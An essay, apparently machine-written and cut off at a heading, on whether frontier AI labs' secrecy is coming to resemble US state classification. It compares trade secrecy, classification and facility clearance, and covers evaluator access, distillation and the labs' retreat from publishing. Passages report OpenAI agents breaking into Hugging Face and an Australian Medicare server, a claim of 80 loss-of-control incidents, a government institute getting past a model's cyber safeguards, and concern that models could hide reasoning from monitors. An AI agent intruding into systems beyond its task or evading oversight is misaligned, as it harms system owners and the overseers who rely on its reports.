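# Whether Frontier AI Labs Are Converging on Classification-Like Secrecy

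## Three established kinds of secrecy, and the labs' open beginnings

Frontier AI labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the 2010s their researchers published much of what they learned, roughly as academic scientists do. The labs now hold back most of their methods, limit what their own staff may know, and in some cases choose customer by customer who may use their strongest models. Some of these habits resemble the way governments handle military secrets, and the US government has begun to review new models under unpublished rules. The labs may be converging on something like state classification, or they may only be guarding business secrets harder than before. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing what classification consists of and how it differs from the other kinds of secrecy that American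 law recognises.

The labs mainly have model weights and algorithmic insights to hide. Weights are the very large set of numbers that make up an AI model, which a computer adjusts little by little during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training and without the limits that the lab puts on its customers. An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems, such as a better arrangement of the network's calculations or a setting that keeps a long training run stable. To steal weights, a thief has to get a file out of the building or off the network, but an employee who changes jobs can take an insight with them in their head.

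The most obvious reason to hide either is commercial. *Introduction*, the opening of a legal commentary on trade secrets, explains that confidential knowledge gives a company an edge because its competitors lack it. Governments have added another reason. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 aims, among other things, to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to the legal-analysis site Lawfare.

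### Trade secrecy, classification and facility clearance

Trade secrecy is the ordinary legal protection for confidential business knowledge. The federal definition, in section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021), covers all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for the federal courts of the western states, makes actual secrecy a separate, third requirement.

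No official has to approve or register a trade secret. Whether the owner took reasonable measures to protect it usually becomes an issue only when the owner sues or a prosecutor brings charges, and the definition doesn't list specific security measures or paperwork that the owner must use. Model weights fit the definition more easily than insights do. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts that an employee has merely memorised can be trade secrets if they pass the same tests, but the employee's personal skills and talents do not count. It is hard to separate a remembered technique from a researcher's skill when the technique amounts to one line of code.

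The definition also has no end date, as its full wording in *Analysis of the Act*, a commentary on the criminal statute, shows. A trade secret lasts as long as it stays secret, unlike a patent, which gives an inventor exclusive rights for a fixed term in return for publishing the invention. Rivals can lawfully end the secrecy at any time, for example by reverse engineering, because the law forbids only improper means of acquiring, using or disclosing the secret.

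Classification is the state's own system, and in the United States it rests mostly on a presidential order. Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the National Archives publish, and the federal rules for contractors still cited it in July 2026. An official may classify information under it only if four conditions hold:

- The official has original classification authority, the power to declare something secret in the first place. It belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials who hold it in writing.
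- The government owns or controls the information, or the information comes from work done by or for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, among them weapons systems, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that one could reasonably expect from disclosure.

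The expected damage determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify must leave the information unclassified, and one in doubt between two levels must choose the lower. The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and it keeps basic scientific research open unless the research clearly relates to national security. So the state may not classify information for the main reason companies keep secrets, which is competition. The condition about ownership and control matters just as much for AI, because private firms make the models, and the government's power over privately made knowledge has its own history and body of law.

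Under the order, "no information may remain classified indefinitely." The official who classifies information must set a date or event for its declassification at the outset. If no earlier date is set, the default is ten years, which the official may extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified once they are more than 25 years old, whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

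The 25-year rule has wide exceptions. Agency heads may exempt nine kinds of information for up to 50 years, or 75 in extraordinary cases, and the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret even longer. Nuclear information falls under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which makes it Restricted Data, secret from the moment it is created. An agency that wants an exemption from the 25-year rule must still give a reason and, for most material, a new date, and an interagency panel can overrule it, whereas the owner of a trade secret doesn't have to justify keeping it secret.

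A private firm that holds the government's secrets does so under a facility clearance. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the clearance as an administrative determination that a company is eligible, from a security viewpoint, for access to classified information up to a certain level. The clearance gives the firm no power to classify information, which only designated federal officials can do. Contractors who write a new document from classified sources carry over the existing markings, a practice called derivative classification.

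A company also cannot obtain a facility clearance just by asking for one. The section of the same regulations on *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires that an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsor the company, and that the company need access for a legitimate government purpose. The company may not use the clearance in its advertising, and if the clearance ends, it must return the classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A lab could therefore guard its weights as carefully as any weapons maker and still have no facility clearance, because the clearance covers access to the government's secrets, not protection of the lab's property.

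### Eight questions and the meaning of convergence

All three bodies of law have to settle the same eight practical questions. They must establish who decides what is secret, who chooses the people allowed to learn it, and whether those people may know everything or only what their job requires. They must also establish how documents, machines and files are kept safe, who can refuse an insider permission to publish, whether anyone checks that people follow the rules, what happens to those who break them, and when the secrecy ends. The three regimes answer these questions as follows.

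| Question | Trade secrecy | Facility clearance | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is secret? | The owner | Federal officials; the firm copies their markings | Officials with written authority |
| Who gets in? | Whomever the owner trusts | A sponsored firm, then its cleared staff | People with a favorable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know |
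| How do the holders divide knowledge? | As the owner sees fit | Need-to-know, contract by contract | Need-to-know, plus special access programs for the most sensitive matters |
| How do they protect it physically? | Reasonable measures | Government-approved containers, vaults and computer systems | Controls that each agency sets on storage, copying, transmission and destruction |
| Who approves publication? | The owner | The government | The official who classified it, a successor or superior, or a delegated declassifier |
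| Who inspects? | Nobody, as a rule | Federal security agencies | The agency itself, and the Information Security Oversight Office in the National Archives |
| How do breaches bring punishment? | Lawsuits and prosecution | Loss of the clearance; sanctions on staff | Reprimand, dismissal, loss of access, criminal penalties |
| When does secrecy end? | When the knowledge gets out | When the government declassifies | On a set date or event, with exemptions |

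Some of these answers are less alike than they look. Any manager can use the term "need-to-know", and a company that limits a project to twenty employees is restricting access as an intelligence agency does. In the order, however, need-to-know means a determination within the executive branch that someone requires the information for a lawful governmental function.

An official who knowingly or negligently classifies something in violation of the order faces the same range of sanctions as one who leaks. People with authorised access who think a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, with protection from retribution and a right of appeal. Trade-secret law has no equivalent sanctions or protections, and an employee who thinks the company is hiding too much has no panel to go to.

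Classification and trade secrecy also end differently. An unauthorised leak does not by itself declassify a document, even if a newspaper publishes it, whereas a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes general knowledge, whoever was to blame.

Convergence means that a lab's answers to these questions become more like those used in classification or facility clearance over time. Testing for it therefore requires evidence from at least two dates, and a description of how strict a lab was in 2026 is not enough. A lab can also converge on some questions but not others. It might come to divide knowledge among its staff much as an intelligence agency does, yet still have no rule about when a secret expires.

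Strict rules alone are weak evidence of classification-like secrecy. Suppose a drinks company locks its formula in a vault, lets two people read it and sues anyone who talks. It is stricter than a government department with a Confidential memo, since the order directs agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to everyone who meets the conditions for access. Yet the company fits the description of a trade-secret owner on every question in the table. The law also gives owners a reason to be strict, because they lose protection if their measures are not reasonable. A sensible owner would probably tighten the rules as a secret gained value and the likely thieves became more capable, without any thought of imitating the state.

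A background check or a closed project is therefore weak evidence of convergence, since ordinary trade secrecy could also explain it. Better evidence would be a change in who has power over what a lab keeps secret, such as an official gaining the power to stop a lab from publishing, an inspector gaining a right of entry, or a rule requiring the lab to open its files after a set date.

### The open starting point

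The comparison can start on December 11, 2015, when OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit research company. In its founding post, OpenAI (2015) promised that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". It also promised to share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. Its backers had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI said that not needing a financial return would let its researchers concentrate on doing good.

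OpenAI's launch post encouraged researchers to publish but did not require it, which is a weaker promise than people sometimes remember. The post also does not mention model weights. Fortune (2015), in its report on the launch, observed that research with commercial ties was often published in papers too, though commercial interests ultimately guided it.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given $38 million in the early years, later sued OpenAI and its leaders. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that his lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury in closing arguments in May 2026 that the defendants had failed to open-source their technology as the founding charter required. The jury ruled for OpenAI on May 18, 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which put the company's value at $852 billion. A jury can side with a defendant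 for many reasons, so the verdict is poor evidence that OpenAI stayed as open as its founders had said it would be.

Google's openness is easier to judge, because the company gave away something very valuable. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network design for translating text that later became the basis of large language models. Earlier designs mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer handles all the words in parallel and lets each one draw directly on the others, through an operation called attention. Each word gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies one word's query by every word's key to get a score for each pairing. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its share.

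There was a snag with long lists. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their product has variance d_k, where d_k is the length of the list. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push softmax into a region where the network gets almost no signal to learn from. So they divided by the square root of d_k, which brings the variance back to 1:

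Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

That division by a square root is an algorithmic insight that a person could take from a lab without copying any files. The Transformer, which combined it with other design choices, beat every previously published single model on English-to-French translation, using less than a quarter of the training compute of the previous best.

Vaswani and colleagues published nearly everything a competitor would have wanted. The paper gives the number of layers (six in each half of the network), the public datasets (about 4.5 million sentence pairs for German, 36 million for French), and the formula for the learning rate, including its 4,000 warm-up steps. It also reports experiments that made no difference, which saves rivals from repeating them. For example, two ways of encoding word order gave nearly identical results. The paper ends with a link to the code.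 Under the trade-secret statute, Google could no longer claim any of this as a secret.

The weights were hardly worth hiding at the time. The larger model had trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, so any group with a similar machine could follow the paper and train its own within a week.

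## Secrecy towards competitors, foreign states and the public

A lab with a frontier model today has far more to hide than Google had in 2017, and it has three groups to hide it from. Competitors could copy the model, foreign states could use it for espionage or war, and the public, including journalists, courts and legislators, could object to what the lab is doing. The same locked server or nondisclosure agreement keeps information from all three, so people can't tell from these measures alone which group the lab is worried about.

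Secrecy towards competitors protects a lead, so its value depends on the size of that lead. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind the leading frontier models, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. If that estimate is roughly right, a technique that only one lab knows may give it an advantage for months rather than decades. After that, the lab could publish the technique with little harm to its competitive position.

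Secrecy towards foreign states is meant to keep a capability out of their hands. Suppose three American labs all know how to build a model that breaks into computer networks. The knowledge gives none of them an edge over the other two, but all three still have reason to keep it from a hostile intelligence service, and so does the US government. A company has trouble defending itself against such a service alone. It needs its own government to warn it about attackers, and the government needs to know what the company has that is worth stealing. A lab that mainly fears foreign spies should therefore share more with its own government while sharing less with everyone else.

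Secrecy towards the public hides a company's conduct and risks and protects its reputation. Google DeepMind researchers have complained that it is hard to publish papers that reflect poorly on the company's models. The value of hiding such things depends on how bad they look and what the company has at stake at the time. Reuters noted in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings. This kind of secrecy doesn't end when a rival catches up, because the facts are still embarrassing.

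The executive order bans classifying information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, so only keeping information from foreign states could justify a Secret classification. Trade-secret law covers secrecy towards competitors. It is poorly suited to embarrassing facts, because it is hard to show that they have the economic value the statute requires. Companies can still keep such facts quiet through contracts or by not mentioning them.

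### Whom the company would tell

Companies don't always give their reasons for keeping a secret, and they have some incentive to give the most respectable one. A better guide to their reasons is whether they would share the information with a rival, their own government, an independent assessor who promises confidentiality, or the public.

It is hard to tell whom a lab is guarding against just because it withholds information from the public, since anything it publishes also reaches rivals and foreign intelligence services. Governments and assessors don't sell competing models, so a lab that tells only them is probably guarding against competitors or foreign states. If it would also tell a trusted American rival, its concern is more likely foreign states. If it withholds something even from people who would keep it confidential, the more likely reason is that the information reflects badly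 on the lab, though this inference is weaker where an assessor might leak or go to work for a competitor.

The table applies the test to what OpenAI and Anthropic did or agreed to in 2025 and 2026.

| Information | A rival | Its own government | An assessor under confidentiality | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Testers may use some models before release | Assessors may use selected versions, some of them unreleased | No |
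| Architecture | No | Not publicly known | Not at Anthropic; OpenAI offers some source code but may withhold intellectual property | No |
| Training data | No | Not publicly known | Selected parts, at OpenAI | In outline at most |
| Evaluation results | Some, for released models | Some; testers also run their own evaluations | Selected results, including some on unreleased models | Selected results |
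| Safety incidents | Only what the lab publishes | Some, with delays | Some, within an agreed scope | Some, often much later |

Two of the government entries are effectively blank because the US government reviews new models under a framework it has not published. Where governments do get access, it can be incomplete. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a way past all the safeguards on cyber requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer reported that the institute could not verify the final version before launch. This example involves a friendly foreign government rather than OpenAI's own.

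Labs treat the secrecy of weights and architecture differently for a practical reason. A lab can let an assessor question a model for months without handing over its weights, but it can't share an architecture this way because anyone who understands it can remember it.

Evaluation results are the least secret item in the table. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published results from their own safety tests of the other's released models. *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet Mezha, reports that Anthropic found worrying behavior in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a tendency to flatter users in most of the models it tested. But Transluce, one of the research organisations that OpenAI admitted as assessors in November 2026, may not share results on unreleased models with the public.

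### DeepSeek and copying through answers

Earlier that August, Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use in training GPT models, Mezha reported. So the two American companies could compare safety results even while one suspected the other of misusing its product. OpenAI's complaint against DeepSeek is a similar dispute, but with a foreign company.

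OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had mimicked its models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A developer sends a stronger model, the teacher, a very large number of questions and stores the replies. The developer then trains a second model, the student, to produce similar replies. If the teacher answered question x with text y, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

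−log P(y | x),

added up over all the stored pairs, where P(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to that answer. The quantity shrinks as the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. Developers train language models on ordinary text with the same calculation, but here the examples come from a model that already performs well. Labs also use distillation on their own models, to make smaller and cheaper versions.

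Distillation produces a student model with its own weights, and the student's developer never sees the teacher's weights or architecture. Securing the teacher's weights therefore does not prevent distillation, because the developer can become a customer and collect the answers that the lab sells to everyone.

City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, published in the summer of 2025, reports the accusation against DeepSeek but gives no evidence for it, and says DeepSeek had yet to address it publicly. It also describes a security clampdown at OpenAI that had been months in the making and escalated after DeepSeek released a rival model in January. OpenAI denied that it was responding to any specific breach. In the newspaper's view, the measures were as much about shareholder value as about guarding state secrets. The comparison is loose, since being valuable doesn't make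 a private model design a state secret, but the point about mixed motives is fair.

DeepSeek competes with OpenAI for users and operates under Chinese law. Blocking it protects OpenAI's lead and may also keep a capability from the Chinese state, and outsiders can't tell from the block which aim mattered more. However, a Chinese company isn't necessarily acting for its government, and the accusation City AM reports is that a competitor copied a product.

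DeepSeek released a later model, V3.2, with open weights, meaning that anyone could download them. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the model's documentation mentioned no safety testing before release, though V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But users can easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so if such a model gained a dangerous ability through distillation, anyone could use it.

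OpenAI's response to the copying would help show whether it mainly fears China or losing its lead. If it mainly fears China, it should give its evidence to the US government and warn other American labs, which face the same copying. If it mainly fears losing its lead, it has reason to block the accounts and keep its detection methods to itself, since leaving rivals such as Anthropic exposed to copying does not threaten that lead.

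### What embedded evaluators may publish

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for letting these evaluators publish their main findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But two people familiar with the talks that followed told Reuters that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

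Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but acknowledged that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Redaction can still remove a good deal, depending on what counts as confidential. Reuters also saw a contract under which evaluators may not publish confidential information without the lab's consent, a common arrangement between technology companies and the firms they work with.

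The companies said they worried that evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals. Under two of the measures being discussed, lab employees would watch the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time. Both measures fit that worry well, and the second would not stop evaluators from publishing something that embarrassed the lab. Editorial control would prevent both leaks and embarrassment, so it is much harder to defend as protection against rivals alone.

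Assessors can reduce the risk of leaks by monitoring and testing their own systems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses AI models for severe risks, sends logs from most of its computer systems to security monitoring, escalates alerts that stay unresolved for twelve hours, and runs security tests and audits at least once a year (METR, 2026).

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stayed off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.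 METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the widest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in this tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

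OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. The terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". That clause comes close to writing the test into a contract, since it allows OpenAI to keep secrets from rivals but not to protect its reputation.

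Other terms, however, limit what Apollo can learn and publish. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI also picks the staff Apollo's assessors can speak with, and may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

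Slack messages presumably contain plenty of discussion of design, so excluding them has some commercial basis. A list of approved interviewees is harder to explain on commercial grounds, because the assessors have already promised confidentiality. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak with people who are not on the list.

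A lab can also influence a report without editing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate. The visit was planned for two days but took six, over three trips, and the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. The two nonprofits told Reuters that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed from the report, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped how they drafted and redacted the report. Some of this restraint is probably unavoidable as long as labs choose their own assessors.

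### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending for an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run its instructions on the Medicare server, where it read parts of internal program files, listed other files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

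OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 while reviewing its models' past activity, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The security team had recorded it internally by August 12. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. The email came 84 days after the breach and 30 days after OpenAI apparently first learned what its agent had done.

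Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called its email to a public mailbox unacceptable. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post summarising OpenAI's own statement, reported that the company later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI had meant to send a detailed account once the investigation was complete, according to the post.

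Competition with other labs can't explain the 30-day delay, because OpenAI's email described the intrusion in a few sentences and revealed nothing about how the model worked. Fear of foreign states can't explain it either. There is good reason to keep an unrepaired security flaw from hostile hackers, but the way to get it fixed is to tell the owner, and the flaw was still there when Services Australia confirmed it on September 15. Australia isn't OpenAI's own government, but its agency owned the server and so had a better claim to know than any regulator in Washington.

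The remaining explanations are concern for reputation and a slow, overcautious investigation, and the record isn't enough to tell which is right. OpenAI found the breach through its own review and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence, which a company trying to hide the incident would be unlikely to do. But it chose to report an intrusion into a government system through a channel that recipients checked once a day. Incident-reporting laws set deadlines rather than leaving such decisions to the company.

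The Australian government was also slow to pass on the news. Services Australia first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. The tabled messages show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, so both sides had an interest in the timing.

The Medicare breach may be one of many. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a court accepts that figure, how many of those incidents OpenAI kept quiet, and from whom, would be much better evidence of its motives than one late email.

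### When the same fact reveals risk and design

A lab could object that the purposes can't be separated so neatly, because the facts that reveal a model's risks also reveal how it works. A person with knowledge of past dealings between labs and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The best example is model reasoning. Since late 2024 OpenAI and others have sold models that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety staff read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't.

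A different architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down, which could make it more capable but also harder to monitor. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 had raised concerns about such designs inside the company, according to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had suspected them of leaking its internal designs to an outside safety researcher, which they deny. The company says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Nobody could fully explain the researchers' safety concern without describing the design.

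The objection succeeds here, and it counts against the arrangements the labs have chosen. Apollo's task at OpenAI includes assessing a claim that if a model tried to subvert its developers, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable. METR has to judge risks at Anthropic without access to the architecture. Both can test how the models behave, but if a design change makes the written reasoning less informative, they may notice only after the change has taken effect.

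Most of the other rows in the table are less of a problem. For METR's review of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic supplied five passages cut from the public version, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR tried to mark each conclusion that rested on evidence the public couldn't see. Readers got the conclusions but had to take that evidence on trust. A framework listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, sorts what companies should disclose about models they use internally into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, with some of it going into public documents and some into private reports to regulators. Companies could disclose much of this without describing a model's architecture.

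The overlap is therefore fairly small, and it is largest for architecture. A lab might shrink it further by telling assessors how a new design affects the written reasoning but not how the design works. Even that could show a competitor that the approach was worth trying, so the lab would still need to trust the assessors to keep it confidential.

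## The retreat from publication

The labs used to describe their models much more openly. In 2019 OpenAI published the size of its newest language model and the amount of text it had learned from, though it held back the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. In 2023 it refused to give the size of its newest model too. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some of its researchers' papers for months and blocking others.

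### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full model because it worried about malicious uses. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's later account of the decision, lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media among these uses.

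The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, then one with 774 million, and finally the full model. The process took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of ways to release AI systems. During that time, OpenAI and outside partners studied potential harms. The company found little evidence of misuse and gave this as one reason for publishing the larger models.

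*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, reported that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively to the decision. Some thought the model was nothing special, or that OpenAI was after publicity. But a few other groups were just as cautious. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of GROVER, a similar system. The university researchers had no chatbot business to protect, so they probably weren't seeking a commercial advantage.

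OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was closer to classification than most of what the labs did later. The company named the harm it expected from disclosure, checked for it, and ended the secrecy within the year. Officials who classify a document must likewise describe the expected damage and set an end date. But OpenAI had no deadline, and no outsider could overrule it. A staged release also fails if the weights leak. Stability AI tried one for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after the company opened hosted access.

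OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gave competitors very little that would help them rebuild the model. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, trained on public and licensed data to predict text and then adjusted using human feedback on its answers. OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

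The report does contain a formula, which shows how carefully OpenAI separated what it would share from what it wouldn't. The company wanted to know how well GPT-4 would perform before spending the money to train it fully, so it trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the part of the loss that extra computing power can't remove. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a thousandth of its compute. Competitors could see from the graph that small training runs can forecast a very large one, but they couldn't tell how large GPT-4's run was because OpenAI had set its compute to 1 on the graph's scale.

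OpenAI did not explain in the report how hiding a model's size makes anyone safer. One possible argument is that publishing the full recipe would help careless or hostile developers build something equally powerful. That argument is stronger for a training method than for a parameter count, although a rival could use even the count to estimate roughly how big a budget it needs. The competitive reason readily explains withholding every item on the list.

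OpenAI also said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name the parties or set a date. The agreements it signed with assessors in November 2026 still let it withhold information to protect intellectual property.

OpenAI's staff were not much more forthcoming in person. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, described the process behind such models to Fortune (2023) as a "recipe for producing magic". Asked how the company had reduced GPT-4's tendency to make things up, he answered, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." A colleague, Jakub Pachocki, did say the model's greater size and additional training data seemed to be part of the reason.

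### DeepMind's review of papers

Google had reason to regret publishing the Transformer. OpenAI built its GPT models on the design, and Google was late to profit from it, as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out. DeepMind's publication rules became stricter after Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023.

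The Financial Times described DeepMind's new publication rules on April 1, 2025. Its report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers must get several internal approvals before publishing. Papers with information that might interest competitors go through a stricter review, and the company can hold strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months.

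According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind can refuse to publish papers that contain sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, or comparisons that make Gemini look bad. DeepMind also blocked some papers that revealed weaknesses in other companies' systems, including OpenAI's, because it did not want to appear hostile.

These reasons for not publishing have little in common. Holding back a technique that would improve a rival's model is ordinary trade secrecy. Holding back an unflattering comparison protects Google's reputation, and a rival could often run the same comparison itself. Refusing to publish a weakness in OpenAI's model is harder to classify, since the information would most help OpenAI and its users. If the flaw were dangerous, DeepMind could tell OpenAI privately and publish once OpenAI had fixed it.

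DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere. That is compatible with what the scientists described, because a lab can publish a great deal and still block the papers that matter most to its competitors. DeepMind's control also extends beyond papers. *Google сплашва служителите си*, a Bulgarian article on a Washington Post report, says DeepMind employees told the Post that many of them had signed a broad promise not to disparage the company as a condition of employment.

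Governments review manuscripts too. In the United States, people who get access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a lifelong agreement to submit their writing for government review before publication. Under the standard agreement, the government promises an answer within 30 working days, though former officials have sued over longer delays. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

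DeepMind and government agencies both review their own authors' work before publication, but on quite different grounds. An agency may remove classified information, while DeepMind reportedly blocks papers to avoid embarrassment and hold back competitors. The executive order on classification prohibits classifying information for either reason.

DeepMind's six-month embargo is far shorter than the ten years that American classification lasts by default, but a paper that DeepMind blocks outright has no release date. A former official can go to court to challenge a government decision to block publication, while a DeepMind researcher would have little basis for a lawsuit because a company may generally decide what its employees publish from their work. Resigning wouldn't give the researcher the right to publish the paper either.

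### Meta closes its weights, then opens some

Meta went further than OpenAI or Google in giving away its models, letting anyone download the weights of its Llama models, the last of which was Llama 4, in 2025. On April 8, 2026, it replaced them with Muse Spark, as Axios reported, and did not release the new model's weights.

Meta had begun to say less about its models before the closure, while it was still releasing their weights. The document that accompanied Llama 4 was short on detail and drew criticism from safety researchers, according to Fortune (2025).

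Meta then partly reversed course. On August 10, 2026, it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged Washington to lower barriers to open models. A company can reverse itself like this whenever its strategy changes, while an official has to follow a procedure to declassify a document.

### Stanford's transparency scores

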